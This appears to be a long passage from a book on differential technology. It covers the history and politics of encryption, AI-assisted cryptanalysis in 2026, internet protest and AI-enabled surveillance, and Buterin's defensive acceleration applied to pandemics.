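On average the attacker finds the key halfway through the search, but that hardly helps when the full search takes 10¹⁹ years, about 800 million times the age of the universe. Using a million times as many computers offsets only 20 bits of key length. The most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the defender can square the number of possible keys for about 40% more work.

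Both people need the key, however, and until the 1970s they had to meet or send a courier to share it. That suited armies and banks better than strangers. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, removed the need to meet. The best-known version, RSA, followed in 1977. With unrealistically small numbers, it works like this:

1. Alice secretly picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11. She publishes their product, 22, along with another number, 3.
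2. Bob wants to send her the number 4. He raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20.
3. Alice raises 20 to the power of 7, her private key, which gives 1,280,000,000. She divides by 22, and the remainder is 4.

Alice can find the 7 because she knows the primes. She subtracts one from each and multiplies the results (1 × 10 = 10), then finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 10. Anyone who can split 22 into its primes can do the same. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, which a computer can multiply in an instant but are extremely hard to recover from the product. Because the method is slow, programs use it mainly to agree on an ordinary key, which then encrypts the rest of the conversation. Alice can also run the steps in reverse, using her private key to produce a digital signature that anyone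 can check with the public one.

An attacker can break RSA by factoring a large number, which is easier than guessing a symmetric key of the same length, so RSA needs longer keys. In September 2026 Eric Lu factored an 862-bit challenge number, which *New RSA number factored* rates as about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. Matching a 128-bit symmetric key takes an RSA key of about 3,072 bits, so between these sizes the defender must add about 40 bits on average to double the attacker's work. Scientific American reports that Lu gave very few details of the method, so it is hard to tell what the result means for larger keys.

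### The campaign to spread it

Programmers working on encryption practised differential technological development before the term existed. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. A Senate bill had called for communications companies to give the government readable copies of messages when the law allowed, and Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before any such law could pass. The following year a group of programmers near San Francisco, who called themselves cypherpunks, began meeting and started a mailing list. They expected little from lawmakers and preferred to write privacy software and give it away.

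At the time, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export encryption only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. PGP soon spread abroad anyway. Customs investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules covered software but not books.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had designed it. Phones with the chip would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key, but two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, for use with legal authorisation. Every call carried a data field identifying the chip, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from faking this field. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher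 at AT&T, pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 possibilities. A user could try random fields until the chip accepted one, usually within an hour or so, and then make calls that the government could not unlock. Few people wanted the phones, and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

The export rules lasted longer. American companies lost business to foreign competitors because of them, and courts began to treat source code as a form of speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption in ordinary retail products after a review. The weak encryption made for export remained in old software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites, including the NSA's, use export-grade keys.

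Winning the right to use encryption did not mean that people used it. In a 1999 experiment by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, twelve people had 90 minutes to send a secure email with PGP. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Encryption became common only when it took no effort to use. Online shops needed it to take card payments, and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, technology companies added it to much more of the web. In 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people, so that only the users' own devices held the keys. The cypherpunks had supplied working code and much of the political resistance, but commerce probably did at least as much to spread encryption.

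### Whom it helps

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway opens *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) with the claim that "cryptography rearranges power: it configures who can do what, from what." He wrote the essay in response to Snowden's disclosures, asking why mass surveillance had grown so easily if cryptographers had spent decades building tools for privacy.

Rogaway argued that a lot of cryptography doesn't help ordinary people, and that some of it helps those who already have power over them. Ordinary encryption tends to favour the weak because it is cheap and easy to share. Identity-based encryption lets people use an email address as a public key, but a central authority generates everyone's private keys and can therefore read all their messages. Differential privacy adds noise to statistics so that nobody can pick out an individual, but its standard version assumes that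 whoever collects the raw data is trustworthy. Rogaway also thought that academics had become too interested in elegant puzzles, and that military funding influenced which ones they chose. He urged them to work on technologies that resist mass surveillance, such as secure messaging.

If everyone had strong encryption tomorrow, governments would gain little, since they have had good ciphers for a long time. Most of the gain would go to people who could not previously keep a secret from a government or a phone company. They include dissidents, reporters protecting their sources, and the far larger number of people who only want to bank online or talk to their families, but also criminals. Encryption therefore favours small groups over large ones more reliably than it favours cooperative groups over power-seeking ones.

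Ransomware is a harder case because its users attack with encryption. A gang breaks into a hospital's computers and encrypts the files with a public key whose private counterpart only the gang holds. Finding that private key by brute force would take the hospital 10¹⁹ years. Adam Young and Moti Yung described the attack in 1996, long before it became an industry. Offline backups defeat the basic version cheaply, so gangs now often copy the files too and threaten to publish them.

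Police have had more success against criminals who use encryption to communicate. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 customers, many of them in organised crime. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators got around the encryption without breaking the cipher. They used the company's servers to install software on the phones that copied messages before encryption or after decryption. By 2023 the authorities had made more than 6,500 arrests and seized or frozen nearly €900 million.

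Any government can use the same approach, and several have put commercial spyware on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. Encryption also leaves metadata exposed, such as who contacted whom and when, which may be enough to identify a source or map a protest movement. But breaking into a phone costs money and risks discovery, so it is practical against hundreds or thousands of chosen people but much less practical against a whole population. For a peaceful majority under an abusive government, this is a large improvement, though the government can still spy on its most prominent critics.

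### Asking for the keys

Some investigators lose evidence to encryption, particularly in child abuse cases, and they argue that courts should be able to authorise searches of phones, as they can of houses. But a way in built for one government may also let another in. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese state hackers had broken into several American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials had long complained about encrypted messaging, but after the breach they advised people to use it.

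In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups protected by its strongest optional encryption, for which Apple holds no keys. The order reportedly covered users worldwide, and British law forbade Apple to confirm it. After the press found out, Apple withdrew the feature from Britain. In August the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had dropped its demand, but the Financial Times reported that in September the government issued a second order, limited to British users. At the start of 2026 people in Britain still could not turn on the feature, though Apple offered it in France.

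In November 2025, the European Union's member states removed compulsory scanning of private messages from their joint position on a proposed law against child abuse material, leaving the final text to negotiations with the European Parliament.

### What AI found in 2026

The calculations so far assume that nobody finds a shortcut. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found one for attacking HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, as the company describes in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and most other public-key systems now in use, so the American standards institute NIST has been choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. HAWK was a candidate and had survived two years of expert review.

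HAWK relies on a puzzle about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that a kind of hidden symmetry would make the puzzle easier, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For HAWK's smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

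*Summary of the HAWK attack* explains why HAWK's proof of security had not prevented this. The proof correctly showed that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve the lattice puzzle, but the puzzle was easier than HAWK's designers had estimated. They could have restored the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but small and fast signatures were HAWK's main attraction. The team confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had been working on a similar attack, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that human researchers had been only one modest step away.

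Claude's other result was much less alarming. It sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, with 7 rounds instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice.

Neither attack threatened a system in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed later discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though without an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies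 did not name the affected systems. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so better programming can't fix them, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies have not cracked it but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

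### Whether to stop looking

According to VandeHei, the NSA asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had agreed. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused. The agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see important findings first. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA denied trying to slow AI after these reports appeared. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but it says that the companies are withholding their methods and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

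Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, distinguishes being careful about publishing discoveries from slowing research. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, so that people have time to replace a weak system before its flaws become public. But she argues that people come to trust ciphers because they have survived determined attempts to break them. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so if responsible researchers pause, the weakness remains for someone else to find. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she benefits commercially from confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

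The HAWK case supports her view. Claude found the flaw before anyone had adopted the system, so the designers could simply withdraw it. If the flaw had been found five years later, companies might have had to replace signatures in millions of devices.

The case for a pause is stronger when a system is already in use. An attack on such a system is dangerous as soon as it exists, because a spy can copy it even if the laboratory never publishes it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. A pause would be most useful if it lasted until people had replaced the vulnerable systems, but American agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing theirs. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If that is roughly right, and rivals' progress doesn't depend on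 theft, a pause would gain only months, while replacing the systems takes years. Better security at the laboratories would address theft directly and let the research continue.

If the NSA gets the first look, it could exploit a flaw before telling anyone who needs to fix it, since the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) warns that restrictions made in the name of safety could give the agency the control over independent cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century. He wrote the essay as Anthropic was banning customers from using Claude to find new ways to break widely used cryptography. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, but conceded that they might also block the design of new cryptography. Cryptographers are a tiny share of Claude's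 users, so the safeguards could still affect many of them.

Anyone can use a cipher, but very few people can judge whether it is secure, so the rest rely on public attempts to break it. If only a few companies and one intelligence agency have the best tools for testing ciphers, everyone else has to trust their judgment. The advantage that encryption offers by its nature would then depend partly on who has access to those tools.

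### Whether the advantage lasts

Defenders can sometimes keep their advantage after attackers find a shortcut. The attack on HAWK roughly halved the effective length of the key, but the attacker's work still grows exponentially with key length, so doubling the length would cancel out the attack. A shortcut that made the attacker's work grow only with the cube of the key length would be much worse, because doubling the key would multiply that work by just eight, and the defender's own work might grow as fast. Some systems have failed that badly, such as SIKE, an earlier candidate for NIST's standards, which Anthropic says turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

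Ciphers like AES, where both sides already share a key, look safer than public-key encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), describes them as deliberately messy, which leaves attackers little structure to exploit. Public-key encryption needs structure, because the owner of the private key must be able to easily reverse a calculation that is hard for everyone else to reverse. People have found only a handful of problems that allow this, and few mathematicians have studied them closely, so Green sees plenty of room for AI to make progress. Pimpale, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky.

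In the worst case, which theorists call Minicrypt, no public-key encryption is secure, but shared-key ciphers and digital signatures still work. Governments could go back to delivering keys by courier, but strangers would need a go-between to supply them with a key, and the go-between could read their messages. The loss would fall mainly on the people who gained most from the spread of encryption and would barely affect armies.

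Even while it lasts, encryption's advantage is weaker than a city wall's in one way, because breaking encryption can also expose old messages. A spy agency can store encrypted messages now and read them when it learns how, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting them. Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years, switching to a new system takes five years, and someone breaks the old system 12 years from now. Messages sent in the first two years are safe, but those sent in the next three are not, and nothing can protect them afterwards. Storing messages to read later favours states with the money to tap cables and keep what they collect.

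The security of the replacements is also uncertain. On 30 November Anthropic published a possible quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which several of the new standards rely on. Goldwasser says the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use and does not affect unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but have fewer patterns for an attacker to exploit. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that being prepared now means being able to change algorithms quickly, since attacks on any one of them may improve. Since 2023, the messaging app Signal has combined an older method with a lattice-based one when two people start a conversation, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

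## The internet as a tool of protest and of surveillance

In the 2000s many people hoped that the internet would help opponents of dictators to organise, and for some years it did. Governments then learned to use the same networks to watch their opponents, and later bought AI that could automate much of this surveillance.

### The hope of liberation technology

In *Liberation Technology*, the political scientist Larry Diamond (2010) gave this hope its best-known name. Diamond used the term for any information and communication technology "that can expand political, social, and economic freedom", meaning mainly computers, the internet and mobile phones. A government can decide what everyone hears by controlling a country's broadcasters, but it has much more difficulty controlling millions of people who can all send messages to one another.

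Digital communication had already helped some protests succeed. In January 2001 Filipinos used text messages to gather more than a million people in Manila within four days, and President Joseph Estrada lost power. In 2003 Chinese newspapers and websites spread the story of Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who died after being beaten in custody. Police had detained him for not carrying a residence permit. The online outrage led the government to announce within months that it would close all its detention centres for migrants, of which there were more than 800.

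Easy communication matters so much to protesters because each person's risk of arrest depends on how many others come. To use invented numbers, suppose the police can arrest 500 people in a night, and people will join a protest only if their chance of arrest is 5% or less. In a crowd of 10,000 each person runs a 5% risk, so the crowd stays together. In a crowd of 2,000 the risk is 25%, so the crowd breaks up. The city may have 50,000 people who would join a large protest, but if none of them can tell whether the others will come, they all stay at home. An easy way to announce a time and place, and to see how many others have promised to be there, can bring them out without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

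Diamond was more cautious than many who borrowed the phrase. He pointed out that the printing press had also helped rulers build centralised states, and that the telegraph, which Victorians expected to bring peace, came before the bloodiest century in history. China already had 50,000 internet police and paid about 250,000 people to post comments in the government's favour. Diamond wrote that "democrats and autocrats now compete to master these technologies", and he thought political organisation and strategy would matter more to the outcome than the technology itself.

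### Evidence that it helped protesters

In December 2011, after a fraudulent parliamentary election, people protested in cities across Russia. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) tested whether VK, the country's main social network, made these protests more likely. Comparing cities with many and few VK users would be weak evidence, because a city full of students may have both more users and more protests.

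The three economists instead used an accident of VK's early history. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited fellow students to join first. Their friends and relatives at home soon followed, so VK spread faster in cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov studied there. Cities that had sent more students a few years earlier or later had no such head start.

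Across 625 cities, 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by an estimated 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by an estimated 19%. Cities where VK later became popular had not been unusually prone to protest before it existed, even in the last years of the Soviet Union.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in an *Online Corrigendum* that their original calculation used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities. With the right ones, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests, but it was no longer statistically clear that they had more VK users, which the argument also requires. The economists blame the way their analysis allowed for each city's distance from both Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The correct distances rise and fall almost together, which makes it hard to separate their effects from those of other factors. When they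 measured distance by road, the link to VK returned, and the estimates were close to the old ones, at about 4.3 percentage points and 18%.

Their explanation is plausible, because dropping either of the two distances also restores the link. But they chose the new measure after the old one failed, and the margin of error for the effect on the chance of a protest is wide, from about 1.6 to 11.6 percentage points. The study is fairly good evidence that VK helped protesters, but it does not reliably show how much.

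VK seems to have done this by helping people to coordinate, as in the example of the crowd, rather than by turning them against the government. In almost every city that had a protest, activists set up VK groups to share practical details. Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had smaller protests, although people discussed the election fraud on both networks. VK had no effect below a certain number of users. The government's share of the vote was, if anything, higher where VK was more popular.

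Basic mobile phones, a much simpler technology, had a similar effect in Africa. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, compared small areas of the continent between 1998 and 2012, as coverage spread. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in areas with more lightning, and they used this to separate the effect of phones from that of wealth or city life. Before phones arrived, people in those areas had protested no less than people elsewhere.

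Mobile phones increased protest only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose. *Liberation Technology*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that when growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose 8 to 23% more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none. The effect was particularly strong in undemocratic countries. Better information accounted for about half of the effect and easier coordination for the rest.

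Manacorda and Tesei suggest that governments let phones spread for the economic gains, despite the political risk. Rulers who wanted those gains therefore had to find ways to make phones and social networks less useful to protesters.

### How governments adapted

The Russian government had no time to prepare for the protests of 2011. In a later summary, also called *Social media and protest participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) warn that their result may not hold where a government expects protests, because it can then censor or manipulate the tools people use to coordinate.

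To learn what China's censors remove, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts opened accounts on many Chinese social media sites, posted different texts at random and watched which ones disappeared. The censors mostly left criticism of leaders and policies alone, but removed posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government. This let people complain but kept them from finding out when and where others would gather. The researchers later estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly cheerful messages that change the subject.

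Some governments shut down or slow the internet. Burma's rulers shut it down in 2007, and Iran's slowed it severely in 2009 while officials searched the traffic for signs of protest. Egypt cut off almost the whole country for five days in early 2011, but the protests continued and President Hosni Mubarak lost power less than two weeks after the connection returned. A national shutdown is expensive because it also stops businesses from working, so governments often cut off only one region or only mobile data. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including 84 in India, which is a democracy.

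Leaving the internet on can help the police more than shutting it down, because protesters post pictures of themselves. In August 2019 a Russian named Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found photographs of this on a public Telegram channel, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of facial-recognition cameras. A court fined him 20,000 roubles. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

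A crowd gives protesters much less safety if the police can identify them afterwards. If the police can arrest 500 people on the night and another 4,500 over the following weeks, a protest needs 100,000 people, rather than 10,000, to bring each person's risk of arrest down to 5%.

### Why fewer uprisings succeed

Nonviolent uprisings have become less successful since the 1990s. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth keeps a record of mass campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. According to figures Chenoweth published in 2020, about 65% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did in the 2010s, although people started more of them in the 2010s than in any earlier decade.

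Digital repression is one possible reason, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Recent campaigns have also relied more on marches and less on strikes, and more of them have had a violent fringe, which scares away supporters. The internet may also be partly responsible for these changes. Organisers who can gather a crowd in days may never build the organisation that older movements needed for a large march and could later use to negotiate, change tactics or survive arrests.

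Another possibility is that the weakest regimes have already fallen. Many communist governments collapsed around 1990, and the autocracies that survived may be harder to overthrow.

Easier communication could lower the success rate while helping protesters overall. If it led to thirty campaigns instead of ten, and ten succeeded instead of six, the rate would fall from 60% to 33%, but four more campaigns would have succeeded. Violent campaigns also did badly in the 2010s, when about 8% succeeded, which suggests that stronger governments explain at least part of the decline. But figures for whole decades can't show how much of it is due to surveillance. Measuring that requires comparing places where the police have more surveillance technology with places where they have less.

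### Facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison within China. It combined news-based records of local unrest with government purchasing records and a register of new software. According to ScienceBlog, the data included 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts.

After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly within the next quarter, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs. Forces that had bought more of the AI then hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, so they seem to have been using it rather than just displaying it.

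Establishing whether the technology works is harder. Police buy the most where they expect the most trouble, so simply counting protests could make it look useless even if it prevented many of them. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already built up more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just due to richer or more modern cities being calmer.

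The weakest part of the evidence is the record of unrest, which comes from software that scans news reports. Police who are good at surveillance may also be good at keeping protests out of the news, and in these data a hidden protest would look the same as a prevented one.

The purchases also helped the companies. The economists followed firms that won their first police contract in an area with a lot of recent unrest. Two years later, such a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. The increase included products for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts from other government departments in the same areas led to less new software.

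One likely reason is that a company working for the police can train its software on images from police cameras, and what it learns is also useful in products for shops and banks. The economists found no sign that other firms lost out.

In Chinese facial recognition, state spending on repression funded research that made repression more effective. Beraja and colleagues call this arrangement an "AI-tocracy", though they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. The case is a counterexample to the common argument that dictatorships are bad at innovation because inventors fear that the state will take what they create and rulers fear change. If so, competition between countries should eventually favour freer ones.

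### Selling surveillance abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same four economists collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Autocracies and weak democracies buy a disproportionate amount of surveillance AI relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. They are also more likely to buy it from China in years of unrest. Mature democracies show no such pattern, and unrest doesn't increase imports of other advanced goods from China.

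These purchases tend to coincide with a decline in the buyer's political institutions. That doesn't show that the cameras caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras, jail editors and rewrite the constitution in the same year.

China is far from the only supplier, as the average number of deals per importing country shows:

| | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
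|---|---|---|
| All surveillance AI deals | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Deals with China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Deals with the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

China accounts for only about a quarter of the deals in the right-hand column. The numbers come largely from company announcements, so they may omit sales that companies prefer to keep quiet, and they don't reflect the size of each deal.

In 2010 Diamond recommended that Western governments ban exports of advanced filtering and surveillance technology to repressive governments, and complained that companies such as Nokia Siemens were willing to sell it. These figures suggest that a ban could still remove many suppliers. But the largest exporter would not take part and would probably gain some of the lost sales.

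### Democracies that adopt the same tools

Mature democracies that import Chinese surveillance AI do not seem to suffer the same decline. Beraja and colleagues found no fall in the quality of their elections. This is somewhat reassuring, but elections can stay fair while the police misuse what they know about people.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared how six surveillance systems operate from day to day, including British police vans with facial recognition, the licence-plate cameras of the American company Flock Safety, Moscow's Sfera, and a platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. They found the same features enabling abuse in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Officials turned administrative records into tools of law enforcement or political punishment,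 the law left gaps, and users ignored procedures that were meant to keep a human in charge. Dividing a system among many agencies and companies didn't prevent abuse, because nobody was clearly responsible.

Flock's network is a divided system, since thousands of police forces can search one another's cameras. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, reported that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches.

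Six cases can't show how common such problems are, and the comparison deliberately ignores enormous differences in scale. According to leaked Chinese documents, the Xinjiang platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps. The British vans have led to nothing similar. Courts, newspapers and elections can still stop a British police force that goes too far. The main danger is that a government bent on seizing power would weaken those checks and then use the cameras it had inherited.

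### Why the advantage changed hands

Protesters had an early advantage partly because young activists understood phones and social networks before the police did, but the police caught up. Protesters were also at a disadvantage because other people controlled the networks, governments had more resources to adapt, and organising in public leaves evidence.

VK shows how much depends on who controls a network. In December 2011 the Russian security service asked Durov to close opposition groups on the site, and he publicly refused. He later said that it had also demanded personal data on people organising protests in Ukraine, and that he had refused. By 2014 he had sold his shares and left the company and the country, and owners on good terms with the Kremlin were in control. People could still form groups and announce meetings on VK, but they now had to trust its new owners with the records.

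Governments could also sustain the contest more easily. A movement of volunteers has to relearn its methods after every defeat, often with its most experienced members in prison, while a police force keeps its staff, budget and suppliers. Tools for getting around censorship existed in 2010, but many required each user to install software and have some technical skill. A government could buy one filtering system for the whole country, and Diamond noted that dictatorships were already sharing their methods with each other.

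The hardest of the three problems to fix is that organisers who want to bring strangers together have to announce a time and place publicly, so the police can see it too. Encryption can hide a private message but not an open invitation or a face in the street. In 2010, people's main protection was the amount of material to monitor. Diamond thought that the Chinese state could not monitor it all, and with 50,000 internet police for 380 million users, each officer would have had to watch 7,600 people. The internet's advantage for protesters therefore depended on how much labour surveillance required, and it shrank as AI made it possible to watch everyone, even though the internet remained just as useful for coordination.

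Letting people coordinate without a central operator could restore some of the advantage. In 2019 protesters in Hong Kong used Bridgefy, an app that passes messages directly between nearby phones and so keeps working during an internet shutdown. The following year researchers at Royal Holloway found that an attacker could read users' messages and work out who was talking to whom.

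## Defensive acceleration and protection against pandemics

Protesters lost much of their early advantage online because governments learned to watch the same networks. Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the weekly signatures for AI chips, wants technologies that are harder to turn against their users. His programme, defensive acceleration (d/acc), would speed up technologies that protect people, favouring those that need no central authority to run them.

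Defensive acceleration (d/acc) dates from November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster, market-driven technological progress. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that delay is very harmful but denied that the pursuit of profit would automatically lead people to the right inventions. He argued that solar panels became so good because decades of concern about the climate had led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He described d/acc to effective altruists as a rebranding of differential technological development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

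Buterin developed the argument in two later essays. *d/acc*, published in January 2025, answered critics who worry about AI. *Balance of power*, published that December, addressed the growth of large organisations. Coordination problems and leaks of knowledge to rivals used to limit that growth. Automation now makes coordination easier, and proprietary software lets a company sell its technology everywhere without giving up control of it. Buterin therefore wants to spread control more widely, for instance by letting people build products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission. Because this would also give more people the means to do harm, he wants better defences for everyone.

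### Mountains and castles

Buterin claims that free societies have historically done best where defence is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest, much as in Schmookler's parable. His main example is Switzerland, where cantons and referendums decide so much that many residents don't know who the president is. He credits both political strategy and the mountains. He makes the same point about Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples stayed beyond the reach of the lowland kingdoms for centuries, and contrasts both places with the open Eurasian steppes. Islands have a similar advantage, because merchants can reach them much more easily than armies can.

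These examples support the argument less clearly than they seem to. France conquered Switzerland in 1798 despite the mountains, and until then the free cantons had ruled subject territories, some taken by force. Buterin relies on James C. Scott's account of Zomia, which describes people who escaped taxes, conscription and slavery by moving uphill, living in small scattered groups and growing crops that soldiers could not easily find or seize. In Schmookler's terms, that is closer to flight than to defence. Scott also thinks the refuge had largely disappeared by about 1950, because roads, aircraft and telephones had brought the state into the hills.

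Strong natural defences have also sheltered harsh governments. The sea protected Japan's shoguns for two centuries. Albania is mountainous, and its communist leader Enver Hoxha added more than 170,000 concrete bunkers while running one of the most repressive states in Europe.

Castles are the most awkward case, because people built them for defence and used them to dominate. Edward I of England built a chain of them to control Wales after conquering it, and fewer than 40 men held the one at Harlech during a revolt in 1294. In the defence model, a castle raised its owner's *d* against both rival lords and the people who lived around it. Buterin is aware of this problem and says he wants defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, not that of feudal lords. The two kinds differ mostly in who can afford them. Lords could afford castles and their peasants couldn't, so castles made lords harder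 to remove.

The history therefore supports a narrower claim than Buterin's. Easy defence protects whoever controls it, so it helps free societies mainly when ordinary people or small communities can own and run it. Even then, it removes only one of the threats they face and does not give them courts or elections.

### Why the programme has three parts

In *d/acc*, Buterin explains the programme by removing one part at a time. Without the preference for defence, people would spread powerful technology as widely as possible. That might prevent one group from establishing a dictatorship. But if attacking is easy, there is a constant risk that a catastrophe will happen, or that somebody will offer protection and then stay in charge permanently.

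Without decentralisation, an authority could protect people by watching everybody. Buterin cites a scenario, originally Bostrom's, in which each person wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for computers to check. He objects that the authority may be the source of the danger, and uses Covid as his example. Governments had funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a political backlash. Scientists still dispute the origin of the virus, but the slow recognition of airborne spread is better documented, and it delayed the kind of protection that Buterin recommends.

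Without acceleration, people would lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever secretly broke the agreed limits would get ahead. Buterin thinks restraint can work for a time, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but not forever.

### Stopping an epidemic with clean air and masks

Buterin applies the programme to supply chains, computers and public information as well as to disease, but disease is his strongest case. Filtering the air in a classroom protects everyone in the room and gives no one the power to infect others. An aggressor could use filters to protect its own people from a disease it meant to release, but if its victims had filters too, the disease would do much less damage. Clean air therefore inherently helps peaceful people, provided that they install the equipment. Buterin takes as his model the clean water that ended cholera epidemics in the nineteenth century.

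Epidemiologists describe how fast a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Above 1, an outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Suppose a new virus has a reproduction number of 3. Air cleaning halves transmission, which leaves 1.5, and masks cut the remainder by 40%, which leaves 0.9:

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

Neither measure would stop the outbreak alone. The table starts with 100 infected people and follows ten rounds of infection, or 50 days if each round lasts five days.

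| | Reproduction number | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Masks only | 1.8 | 36,000 |
| Clean air only | 1.5 | 5,800 |
| Both | 0.9 | 35 |

With both measures, the outbreak would end after about 1,000 infections in all, including the first 100.

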